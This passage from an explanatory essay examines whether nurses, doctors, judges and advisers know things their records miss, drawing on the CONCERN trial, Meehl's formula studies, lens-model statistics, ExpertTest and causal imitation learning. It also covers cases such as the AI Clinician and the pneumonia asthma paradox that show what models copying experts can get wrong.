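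The increase in intensive care transfers may be part of how the score helped. Rossetti and colleagues argue that moving a patient early gives doctors time to prevent something worse. Early transfer also has a drawback, since some of those patients might have recovered on the ward. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher at Johns Hopkins who admires the trial, asks whether a given rescue was necessary.

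The transfers also complicate the death count. The analysis stopped at each patient's first event, so someone who moved to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer. If the score led to more transfers, it could have shifted some deaths out of the count. This probably doesn't explain the whole result. At the usual-care rates, the group with the score would have had about 447 transfers and 314 deaths, so it had 58 more transfers and 133 fewer deaths than expected. Even if 58 extra patients had all died in intensive care, more than half of the difference would remain. (The calculation is crude, because the score may also have changed which patients moved.)

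The raw death rates, 0.55 and 0.95 percent, exaggerate the benefit somewhat because, by chance, the usual-care group included 12 of the 21 intensive care units, where patients are more likely to die. The adjusted hazard ratio accounts for this imbalance. NEJM Clinician reports that hospitals would need to use the score for 250 patients to prevent one death. Applying the adjusted reduction to the usual-care death rate gives a figure nearer 300, which would still be an impressive result for an intervention as simple as a coloured icon.

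Rossetti and colleagues also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any of the trial's events. If a yellow or red score led doctors to discuss such orders sooner, the trial would have excluded more dying patients from the group with the score. The original plan included data from each unit for the six months before the trial, which could have shown whether the two sets of units already had different death rates. The researchers dropped this comparison because patients moved between units too often for a unit-by-unit analysis.

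The trial's main limitation as evidence about unrecorded judgement is that the control group got usual care. A similar icon based on vital signs, with the same training and the same prominent place on the screen, might also have saved lives. The trial is strong evidence that showing clinicians this score helps, but it can't separate the value of the nurses' worry from the value of a well-designed alert.

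### When the marks change meaning

CONCERN detects that somebody was worried, and a doctor who clicks on the icon can see that the nurse has been measuring more often. The doctor still has to ask her why. She may not have been the one who noticed. Gleason points out that a relative may have rushed to fetch the nurse, or that a care assistant may have decided to take extra readings.

The marks also depend on someone continuing to watch the patient. If nobody notices that a patient is getting worse, nobody takes an extra reading, and the score stays green. The green score could then reassure a busy nurse who might otherwise have checked on the patient. Replacing some of the nurse's visits with automatic sensors could have a similar effect, because nobody decides to take a blood pressure reading that a machine takes every ten minutes.

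Staffing can change how much risk a missing check indicates. Suppose the invented ward loses some nurses, and those who remain make extra checks on only 30 percent of the patients who aren't their usual selves and 2 percent of the others. Without escalation, a patient with no extra check would then have about a 9 percent chance of deteriorating, but a model trained before the cuts would still estimate 5 percent. A new rule can instead make the model overestimate risk. If managers order extra checks for everybody, the model will give every patient a 30 percent risk, when the average is 11.5 percent.

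Gleason adds that charting habits differ between wards and between nurses on the same ward. When a shift gets busy, which can happen when patients are sicker, nurses may take readings on time but enter them much later. CONCERN uses entry times, so these delays could make its signal less reliable when it matters most.

Money also affects what gets recorded. Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which payments for depression screening greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* (2025) describes a subtler case with two fluids given to patients with sepsis. Albumin costs more than the alternative, so patients who receive it are more likely to get a billing code for sepsis. Among those given the cheaper fluid, only the most severe cases get the code. Comparing only patients with the code therefore makes albumin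 look better than it is.

An alert can also change the behaviour it relies on. A nurse who learns that an extra blood pressure reading helps to turn the icon yellow may take one to get a doctor's attention. Gleason thinks this could be good because it would encourage nurses to show their worry. But the reading would then be a deliberate message, and a nurse who had been criticised for false alarms might stop taking extra readings. Rossetti and colleagues foresaw that nurses' habits might shift and planned to update the model every three months. After an interim check at the first site, they decided it didn't need updating and used the same version throughout. The trial ran for only a year at each site, so it couldn't show whether the model would need updating once a generation of nurses had trained with the icon on their screens.

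## Telling private knowledge from noise

A nurse who takes an extra blood pressure reading may have noticed that something is wrong, or she may just check some patients more often than others. Psychologists have spent about seventy years comparing experts with simple formulas, and their results suggest that much of the judgement that records can't explain is noise.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs information about a person in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the information in a fixed way, such as by adding up points. He found about 20 studies that had tried both on the same question, such as who would complete a training course or break parole. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all but one.

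William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas in 2000. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were clearly better in 6 to 16 percent. The pattern also held for more experienced experts.

Grove and colleagues found that experts did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which lets a clinician notice a person's manner, hesitations and dress. If clinicians mostly used such cues well, interviews should have narrowed the gap. This weakens one possible defence of unspoken knowledge, that many of these experts worked only from a file and so had no chance to notice anything it left out.

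Experts may be good at noticing things even when they are bad at combining them. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, three pathologists looked at biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated nine features of each slide and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine separate ratings did to some extent, so the separate ratings contained useful information that the overall ratings left out.

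### Models of judges

A formula can outperform an expert even when it is fitted without the correct answers. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using only the patients' scores on a personality test. For each psychologist, he fitted a linear model (a weighted sum of the scores) to that psychologist's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. Most of the models still predicted those diagnoses better than the psychologists they were based on.

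The models did only slightly better than the psychologists. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), gives the average correlation with the true diagnosis as 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for their models. Random weights with the correct signs scored 0.30, and equal weights scored 0.34.

Models of judges do well because people are inconsistent. A psychologist who sees the same profile twice may judge it differently, perhaps because of tiredness or the previous patient. A model of that psychologist applies their average policy every time.

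Behaviour cloning also fits a model to an expert's decisions, so a clone can outperform its expert for the same reason. Whether it does depends on what the averaging removes. On the invented ward, where every patient has the same vital signs, a clone of the nurse would lose everything she knows about which patients aren't their usual selves. If she had been choosing one patient in four at random, the clone would lose nothing of value. Goldberg's psychologists are closer to the random case, partly because they had only the test scores, so they couldn't have known anything about a patient that the model lacked.

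### The broken leg

Meehl gave the best-known example of when an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts with 90 percent confidence that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. Then someone learns that he has just broken his leg and is in a cast that won't fit in a cinema seat. That person should ignore the formula. Broken legs are so rare that whoever built the formula had no reason to include them, and probably no data to estimate their effect.

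Meehl did not think this justified overruling formulas often. A broken leg is an objective fact with an obvious effect, whereas clinicians are tempted to treat every unusual detail of a case as a broken leg. If they overrule the formula ten times and are right four times, they would have done better to leave it alone. An outside analyst faces the same temptation, because an invented broken leg can explain any surprising choice. (For this reason, one kind of inverse reinforcement learning looks for the smallest amount of private information that would account for what people did.)

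### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured judgement as looking at the world through a lens made of cues. A doctor can't see directly whether a patient will deteriorate, so she relies on cues such as pulse and colour, which predict the outcome with varying reliability. In the 1960s other researchers turned this idea into an equation that separates the part of a judgement that a formula can reproduce from the part it can't.

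The researcher fits two linear models to the same recorded cues. One predicts the outcome, and the other predicts the judge's opinion. The correlation $r$ between the judge's opinions and the outcomes is then

$$r = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $R_e$ is the correlation between the outcomes and the first model's predictions, so it measures how predictable the world is from the recorded cues.
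- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judge's opinions and the second model's predictions. It measures how consistently the judge follows a linear rule.
- $G$ is the correlation between the two models' predictions, and is high when the judge gives the cues roughly the right weights.
- $C$ is the correlation between the errors of the two models. It is positive if, when the judge is gloomier than the cues would suggest, the patient also tends to do worse than they would suggest.

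Noise lowers $R_s$ and leaves $C$ at zero. Valid private knowledge also lowers $R_s$, because it makes the judge depart from the linear rule, but it raises $C$.

Suppose that $R_e$ and $R_s$ are both 0.8 and the judge weights the cues perfectly, so $G = 1$. The first part of the equation is then 0.64, and the two square roots multiply to 0.36. Replacing the judge with the model of the judge makes the rule perfectly consistent, which gives a correlation of $G R_e$, or 0.80. The judge beats the model only if

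$$0.64 + 0.36\,C > 0.80$$

which requires a $C$ above about 0.44.

But the judge may be worth consulting at much lower values of $C$. If the researcher gives the best formula the judge's opinion as one more input, its correlation with the outcome rises from $R_e$ to

$$\sqrt{R_e^2 + (1 - R_e^2)\,C^2}$$

| $C$ | Judge alone | Model of the judge | Best formula plus the judge's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
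| 0 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

In the middle row, the judge is less accurate than the formula, but adding the judge's predictions still improves the formula. Testing whether an expert or a formula is more accurate therefore can't show whether the expert has private knowledge, though most studies since Meehl's have been tests of this kind.

The judge needs less private knowledge to win when the recorded cues are poor. If $R_e$ were 0.4 instead of 0.8, any $C$ above about 0.15 would be enough.

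### How large is C?

In *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007), Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model results from 78 papers, covering 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. (The published version, from 2008, covers 249 tasks.) The averages were close to those in the worked example, with 0.79 for $R_e$, 0.80 for $R_s$ and 0.81 for $G$. The average $C$ was only 0.05, and the median was zero.

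| Tasks | Average $C$ | Judge | Model of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Novice judges | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Expert judges | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Researchers supplied the cues | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Judges had to find or assess the cues themselves | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

These averages are weaker evidence against private knowledge than they seem, because most of the tasks gave it little chance to appear. About four in five were laboratory tasks, and in many of these the experimenters made up the cases, so the judges had nothing to discover beyond the cues on the page. When a paper didn't report $C$, Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero, which was reasonable for invented cases but lowers the average.

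The rows for experts and for judges who found their own cues are more relevant to a hospital ward, and $C$ was several times higher in both. With the experts' average values, the equation gives a break-even $C$ of about 0.23, and their actual $C$ of 0.17 was not far below that. Only 27 of the tasks involved experts, though, and those tasks differed from the others in several ways. The models' scores also come from the lens model equation rather than from tests on new cases, which probably inflates them a little.

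Even a high $C$ doesn't prove that an expert used anything outside the record. Suppose that a low pulse is worrying only in patients with a fever. A doctor who knows this will correctly depart from any linear rule, which raises $C$. But pulse and temperature are both in the record, and a more flexible model could learn the combination.

### Swapping doctors' decisions

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that covers every possible model, linear or not. If an expert adds nothing to the record, then among cases with identical records the expert's decisions should be unrelated to the outcomes. With $x$ for the record, $a$ for the expert's decision and $y$ for the outcome, this is written

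$$y \perp a \mid x$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Their procedure, ExpertTest, checks this as follows:

1. Sort the cases into pairs with the same record, or as nearly the same as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the expert's two decisions, so that each patient gets the decision the expert made about the other.
3. Count the mistakes in the altered data.
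4. Repeat the coin tosses many times, and see how often the altered decisions do at least as well as the real ones.

If the expert had no extra information, a swap is as likely to help as to hurt, and the real decisions will look like any other shuffle. If almost every shuffle does worse, the expert could tell apart cases that look identical in the records. The proportion of shuffles that do at least as well as the expert is, in effect, the p-value.

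Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with bleeding in the gut. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, adds up points for nine facts, such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted. The researchers counted admission as the right decision if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or was sent home and came back with bleeding within 30 days. About 42 percent of the patients had one of these outcomes.

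| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Share of patients with a bad outcome who were admitted | Share of other patients who were sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 0.55 | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 0.53 | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 0.79 | 73% | 84% |

The doctors' accuracy was 0.55, against 0.79 for the best threshold, but accuracy gives the same weight to a needless night in hospital as to sending home someone who is about to bleed to death. The most accurate threshold would have sent home roughly 400 patients who went on to have a bad outcome, which no emergency department would accept. The doctors sent home about 15. A threshold of 0 is as cautious as the doctors were and slightly less accurate. A threshold of 1 would have spared noticeably more people an admission, but would have missed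 about one more bad outcome in every hundred.

The swaps gave a much clearer result. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs in which both patients had identical values for all nine facts as the score codes them. Swapping the doctors' decisions would have created mistakes in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. It would have made no difference in the other 956, usually because doctors had admitted both patients or because both had the same outcome. None of the 1,000 shuffles did as well as the real decisions. The result doesn't depend on how anyone weighs a needless admission against a missed one, because each swap that changes the number of mistakes creates or removes one of each.

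These doctors were less accurate than a formula but still knew something that the formula left out. Alur and colleagues show in a simulation how this can happen. An outcome depends equally on two factors, plus some chance, and an algorithm is given only the first. The expert sees both but notes only whether each is above or below average, and adds some random error. The expert's average squared error is 2.67, twice the algorithm's 1.33. ExpertTest nevertheless detected the expert's extra information in 94 percent of simulated datasets. When the researchers added the second factor to the record, leaving the expert no private information, the test gave a false positive only 3 percent of the time.

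### What the swaps can't show

The test compared the doctors with nine facts, a small part of a hospital record. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous but don't count towards the score. A doctor can learn about them by asking the patient, but they may also be listed in the patient's file, and a model trained on the whole file could then use them. The score also rounds its measurements into a few bands, so two patients treated as identical may have had rather different blood pressures. The researchers repeated the test with the exact measurements and got 36 harmful swaps and 6 helpful ones, which suggests that rounding explains only a little of the result.

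Matching on the whole file would be a better test of unrecorded knowledge, but it is impossible in practice because no two patients share thousands of readings and notes. Loose matches can make the test find private information where there is none. This happened every time in one simulation when the researchers forced all 500 cases into pairs, because many of the pairs weren't alike and the expert had good recorded reasons for treating them differently. With a large record, it is more practical to check whether the expert's decisions improve a good model's predictions, as with nurses' worry, although a weak model may miss information that is in the file.

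Alur and colleagues also assume that the expert's decision doesn't change the outcome, which is a bigger problem on a ward. Suppose the invented ward has 1,000 pairs of patients, and the nurse escalated one patient in each pair. If 10 percent of escalated patients and 2 percent of the others deteriorate, swapping her decisions would add mistakes in about 98 pairs and remove them in about 18. The test would correctly show that she knows something. But if the doctors prevented deterioration in every patient she escalated, the counts would become 0 and 20, and she would appear to do worse than chance because her escalations had led to effective treatment.

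The bleeding study partly avoids this problem because the emergency doctor decided only whether to admit the patient, and a different specialist usually decided on urgent treatment.

### College advisers

In many jobs, the main aim is to change the outcome. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted ExpertTest to advisers at Georgia State University, who were part of a randomised trial of more intensive advising. Software flagged students at risk of failing, and the advisers met them and decided what to do. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with the 520 students in the programme. After each meeting, they ticked what they had done on a list of 20 actions, such as correcting a student's timetable or sending the student to an instructor.

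Schechtman and colleagues tested whether the advisers' actions were related to students' later grades, or to whether they stayed enrolled, among students who were alike in the facts an algorithm could have used. They found a relationship for five of the actions. From this they estimate that two thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted", meaning that the adviser used information the algorithm lacked to choose an action that would help that student.

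An adviser who senses that a student is about to fail and gives useless advice would also pass the test, because the advice would go to students who later did badly. Schechtman and colleagues say that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for expert targeting, and they prove that no analysis of such logs can establish such targeting without an experiment. The trial found that the programme raised graduation rates, but it randomised students to the whole programme, not to individual pieces of advice. At a 5 percent significance threshold, about one in 20 useless actions would also pass by chance for each outcome tested.

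The 1,888 comments advisers wrote about their meetings make the result more believable. The comments mention money troubles, family circumstances and career plans, and the researchers could see advisers using these facts to decide what to suggest. Some of this "non-algorithmic" knowledge was therefore in the university's files, and a language model could read it, although the warning software didn't use it.

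### Outcomes that nobody sees

Every method described so far requires outcome data, but the expert's decision often determines whether the outcome is observed. When a judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this as the selective labels problem, in which the data include outcomes only for the cases that the decision-maker approved.

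A judge's real private knowledge can make an algorithm look better than it is. Suppose that judges release young defendants only when their families come to court, and that nobody records whether the families came. The released defendants will mostly behave well. An algorithm trained on their outcomes will rate young defendants as safe and recommend releasing even those whose families stayed away. Because the judges detained those defendants, the records contain no outcomes that could reveal the error.

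*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with judges without having to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The method relied on some judges being more lenient than others. Within a court, chance largely decides which judge gets a case, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with the defendants that lenient judges had released, whose behaviour they could observe. They had an algorithm choose which of these to jail as well, until it had jailed as many as a strict judge would. They then compared the crimes committed by the remaining defendants with those committed by the people strict judges had released.

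Kleinberg and colleagues found in simulations for New York City that their algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime. They also repeated Goldberg's comparison on a much larger scale by training a model to predict the judges' decisions. Releasing people according to this model gave better results than the judges' own decisions. On average, then, whatever the judges were responding to beyond the recorded facts made their decisions worse.

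Bail judges also have poor conditions for learning. A judge who jails a harmless person gets no sign of the mistake, so the feedback that makes intuition trustworthy is missing for the people who worried the judge most.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Many courts now give judges an algorithm's recommendation and let them overrule it. If judges were good at spotting decisive facts that the algorithm lacks, their overrides should improve on the recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this with 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. The judges overruled it in 18 percent of cases. They jailed 12 percent of the people it recommended releasing, and released 54 percent of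 those it recommended jailing.

A judge might overrule the algorithm just because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, which doesn't show how skilled she is. The researchers therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. To do this, they had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. They plotted each judge's rate of defendant misconduct against her release rate and extended the line to an imaginary judge who releases everybody. Because chance largely decides which judge a defendant gets, the end of the line estimates the misconduct rate if all defendants were released. They repeated this for the defendants below each risk score to get the algorithm's results at every release rate.

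About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6 percentage points), and the other 10 percent did better. About 69 percent of all judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this estimate is rougher (standard error 14 points). On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

Releasing everybody would have produced a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent, compared with 15.9 percent among the people whom judges did release. Out of every 100 defendants, the judges released 83, of whom about 13 misbehaved. If they had released all 100, about 15 would have misbehaved. The judges prevented some misconduct, but less than they would have by jailing 17 people at random.

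The findings depend heavily on the extended line. Without it, and without any other use of the chance assignment of judges, the data are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 98 percent of judges doing worse than the algorithm. But the results held up when the researchers drew the line in different ways, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, in case the judges were concentrating on the worst crimes.

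Some overrides probably have little to do with what a judge believes about the defendant. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in borderline cases, apparently because a judge who has followed official advice is less open to blame if something goes wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to jail someone. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct rates hardly changed. A model trained on decisions from those weeks could treat choices driven by fear of voters as judgements about the defendants.

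### What the better judges did differently

Judges who did well against the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so the differences between judges were not just luck. Years of experience made no clear difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a more skilled and a less skilled group. The division is rough, because they put a judge in the less skilled group only if they were at least 90 percent sure that she did worse than the algorithm. The two groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so it would be hard to tell them apart from a log of their decisions. They then built a model of each group's decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The more skilled judges did better than the model of their decisions,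 as an expert with a high $C$ would, while the less skilled judges did worse than theirs, as Goldberg's psychologists had.

The less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey about how they set bail, the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic facts such as race, while the skilled judges put more on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

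In this court, much of the judges' private knowledge was written down. The judges usually made up their minds before the hearing, based on a written report of the defendant's circumstances, and the hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. The report described the charges in detail, and court staff could add warnings, for example that a defendant seemed mentally ill or might threaten a witness. The algorithm used none of this. A model that could read the whole report would have most of the information that the skilled judges had. But if it learned by copying all 62 judges, it would mostly copy the ones who used that information badly.

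## Copying an expert who sees more than the learner

A model trained to copy the nurse on the invented ward receives only the vital signs, which are the same for every patient, so it can't distinguish the patients who aren't their usual selves from the rest. We can calculate how much harm this does from the ward's numbers.

### The clone on the ward

The best-fitting clone reproduces the nurse's average decision. It calls a doctor for 25 percent of patients, as she does, but chooses them at random. It agrees with her when both call or neither does:

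$$0.25 \times 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.625$$

Among patients who aren't their usual selves, the clone calls a doctor for only a quarter. The share of all patients who deteriorate is then

$$0.25\,(0.25 \times 0.10 + 0.75 \times 0.40) + 0.75 \times 0.02 \approx 0.096$$

| Policy | Patients escalated | Agreement with the nurse | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse | 25% | 100% | 4.0% |
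| The clone | 25%, at random | 62.5% | 9.6% |
| Never escalate | 0% | 75% | 11.5% |
| Escalate everyone | 100% | 25% | 4.0% |

How often a model agrees with the expert is a poor guide to its safety here. A developer who chose between models by how often they matched the nurse would rank the clone below a model that never calls a doctor, even though more patients would deteriorate under that model. A model that escalates every patient matches her least often, yet it protects patients as well as she does, with four times as many calls.

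More data makes the clone's calling rate more accurate, but the clone still chooses patients at random. The rate's typical error falls from about 4 percentage points with 100 logged patients to about 0.4 with 10,000.

When the action is a quantity, such as a speed or a dose, a clone may choose a value the expert never would. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, give the example of a car that learns from drivers without knowing the speed limit. If drivers go at 40 kilometres per hour on mountain bends and 120 on motorways, and the data contain equal amounts of both, the car may learn to drive at 80 everywhere.

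### Outcomes that point the wrong way

Adding outcomes to the log leads to worse results on this ward. Of the patients for whom the nurse calls a doctor, 10 percent deteriorate, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A learner that treated this difference as causal would estimate that calling a doctor makes deterioration five times as likely, and would recommend never calling. The deterioration rate would then rise from 4.0 to 11.5 percent.

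*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a real case from the 1990s. A large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But a simpler system trained on the same data produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

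Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked so well. Sending them home as "low risk" would have taken away the care that made them look safe. The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected for asthma, but they couldn't find out what else the networks had got wrong, so they chose a less accurate model whose weights they could read and change.

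Caruana and colleagues later analysed 14,199 of these patients with a newer kind of model that is both accurate and easy to inspect. Asthma again seemed to protect patients, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that patients with those two conditions also got earlier or more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 talk abstract, adds heart disease to the list. It suggests that the original neural networks had probably learned these patterns too, and that no one noticed because the rule-based system had produced no rules about them.

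An expert can repair such a model by deleting the asthma term or by changing it so that it raises the predicted risk. This works only if somebody recognises that the pattern is absurd, and even then nobody can tell from the data how large the corrected risk should be.

The pneumonia data included asthma, the doctors' reason for intensive care, but intensive care wasn't among the 46 facts the model used. The ward's log has the opposite gap, since it includes the treatment but not the reason for it. A developer can often fix a missing treatment by adding it to the model, but fixing a missing reason requires information that nobody stored.

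### The AI Clinician

The same difficulty is central to a dispute about treating sepsis. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used offline reinforcement learning to look for better doses. They trained their "AI Clinician" on the hospital records of 17,083 intensive care patients from Boston. The program divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted every block into one of 750 states according to the patient's condition. For each state, Komorowski and colleagues then calculated which doses gave the best expected survival at 90 days.

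In a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose doctors happened to give the doses the AI Clinician recommended. The invented ward shows how this comparison can mislead. Suppose an algorithm there recommends never calling a doctor. Only 2 percent of patients deteriorate when the nurse's decision matches this advice, compared with 10 percent when it doesn't, yet following it for every patient would nearly triple the number of deteriorations. Similarly, intensive care doctors may depart from the usual dose because a patient looks worse than the numbers indicate.

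Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, challenged the claims by examining the treatment that such a system would recommend for individual patients. They also found that a policy of giving no drugs usually seemed to do better than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the method evaluates a policy using patients whose actual treatment agreed with it, and the patients who received no drugs were the healthiest. They argue that the AI Clinician can't have benefited from this in the same way, because it recommends higher doses of vasopressors than doctors gave on average.

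That answers the particular objection about untreated patients. It doesn't show that patients who got the recommended dose were otherwise like those who didn't.

The reply also reports that when simulated patients were treated as the doctors had treated the real ones, 22.47 percent died, compared with 22.5 percent of the real patients. But a model can pass this check and still be badly wrong about a different policy. A model fitted to the ward's log would predict the nurse's 4.0 percent exactly. It would also predict 2 percent if nobody ever called a doctor, when the true figure is 11.5 percent.

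As a safeguard, Komorowski and colleagues limited the AI Clinician to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had given the recommended treatment to more than 5 percent of patients. In the other 237, the treatment was rarer, and the doctors who chose it may well have had unusual reasons.

Jeter and colleagues described a patient whose doctors tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that "external factors most probably explain this peculiar profile" and asked about the patient's clinical context. They also reasonably pointed out that the critics had used their own model and a much smaller group of patients. But if unrecorded facts can explain a puzzling decision about one patient, they may also explain many of the decisions the AI Clinician learned from.

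Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use and needed testing on new patients. Later, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studied clinicians' acceptance of recommendations from a model of this type, and *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) used 24 patient scenarios to measure how the AI Clinician's suggestions affected prescribing. Neither kind of study can show whether the advice helps patients. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), a review by Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, describes most of the evidence on individualised fluid treatment as retrospective. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026) calls for attention to causes, and for prospective evaluation, before hospitals use such systems.

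### When a copy can match the expert

The standard guarantees for cloning and inverse reinforcement learning assume that the learner sees whatever the expert sees, as *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) worked out when copying can match the expert's performance without this assumption.

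Their example uses drones that film motorway traffic from above. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which drivers also respond to. The test starts from a *causal diagram*, a drawing with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects, and works as follows:

1. Erase every arrow that leaves the expert's action. Any remaining connection between the action and the result must come from something other than the action's own effect.
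2. Look for a set of recorded inputs that, once we know their values, blocks all of those remaining connections.
3. If there is such a set, clone the expert using only those inputs. The clone's results will match the expert's on average.

Writing $X$ for the action, $Y$ for the result and $Z$ for the recorded inputs, the condition is

$$Y \perp X \mid Z$$

in the diagram with the arrows erased. Zhang and colleagues call this the π-backdoor criterion, and they prove that it is both necessary and sufficient. If no set of inputs meets it, the diagram alone can't guarantee that any copy will match the expert, although the particular numbers in the data sometimes still make it possible.

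The motorway example fails the test because the tail light affects both whether the driver accelerates and whether accelerating works out well. Zhang and colleagues give a version in which every variable is 0 or 1 and the driver always earns a reward of 1. Given the recorded positions and speeds, the tail light is equally likely to be on or off, so the footage shows the driver accelerating half the time. A perfect clone also accelerates half the time, but at random because it can't see the tail light, and it earns 0.5 on average.

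The example passes the test if we remove the arrow from the tail light to the result. The light then affects the result only through the driver's reaction, so it doesn't matter that the clone reacts at random. By the same test, a clone on the ward could match a nurse who called doctors on a whim, but not the actual nurse, because her cue predicts which patients will deteriorate.

A learner can also copy an expert successfully when the record contains enough to reconstruct what the expert noticed. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) gives the example of a driver who responds to car horns and a self-driving car that has cameras but no microphone. If the cameras show the cars in front, behind and to the side, and these determine when a horn sounds, the self-driving car can learn to respond correctly without hearing the horns.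 Without the side cameras, every policy available to it scores 0.5, compared with the driver's 1.

Kumor and colleagues extend the test to a series of decisions. Suppose an expert bases the first decision on a fact hidden from the clone, and the measurement that guides the second decision partly reflects the same fact. The expert's two decisions fit together. The clone has the measurement for the second decision but had to guess the first, so its two decisions don't fit together. The extended test avoids this error by working backwards from the last decision, assuming at each step that the clone will make all the later ones. It also allows for cases where a good later decision makes an early mistake harmless.

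A hidden input may matter only in certain circumstances. Jamshidi and colleagues give the example of heavy traffic, where drivers can't reach the speed limit, so a car that doesn't know the limit can still copy them. Knowing about such exceptions lets a learner copy more experts, but Jamshidi and colleagues prove that checking for these exceptions is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large diagram.

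All of these tests depend on the diagram, which someone has to draw. They can't derive it from the log, because a nurse who acts on a whim and one who is perceptive can leave identical records of calls.

A diagram can also show which recorded inputs to ignore. In Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, a simulated ant-like robot learns to cross a maze from an expert that can see which way the robot is facing. The learner can't see this, but it has a compass that wind disturbs. In the training data, the compass reading is correlated with the expert's turns. When the wind changes, a clone that relies on the compass walks into walls.

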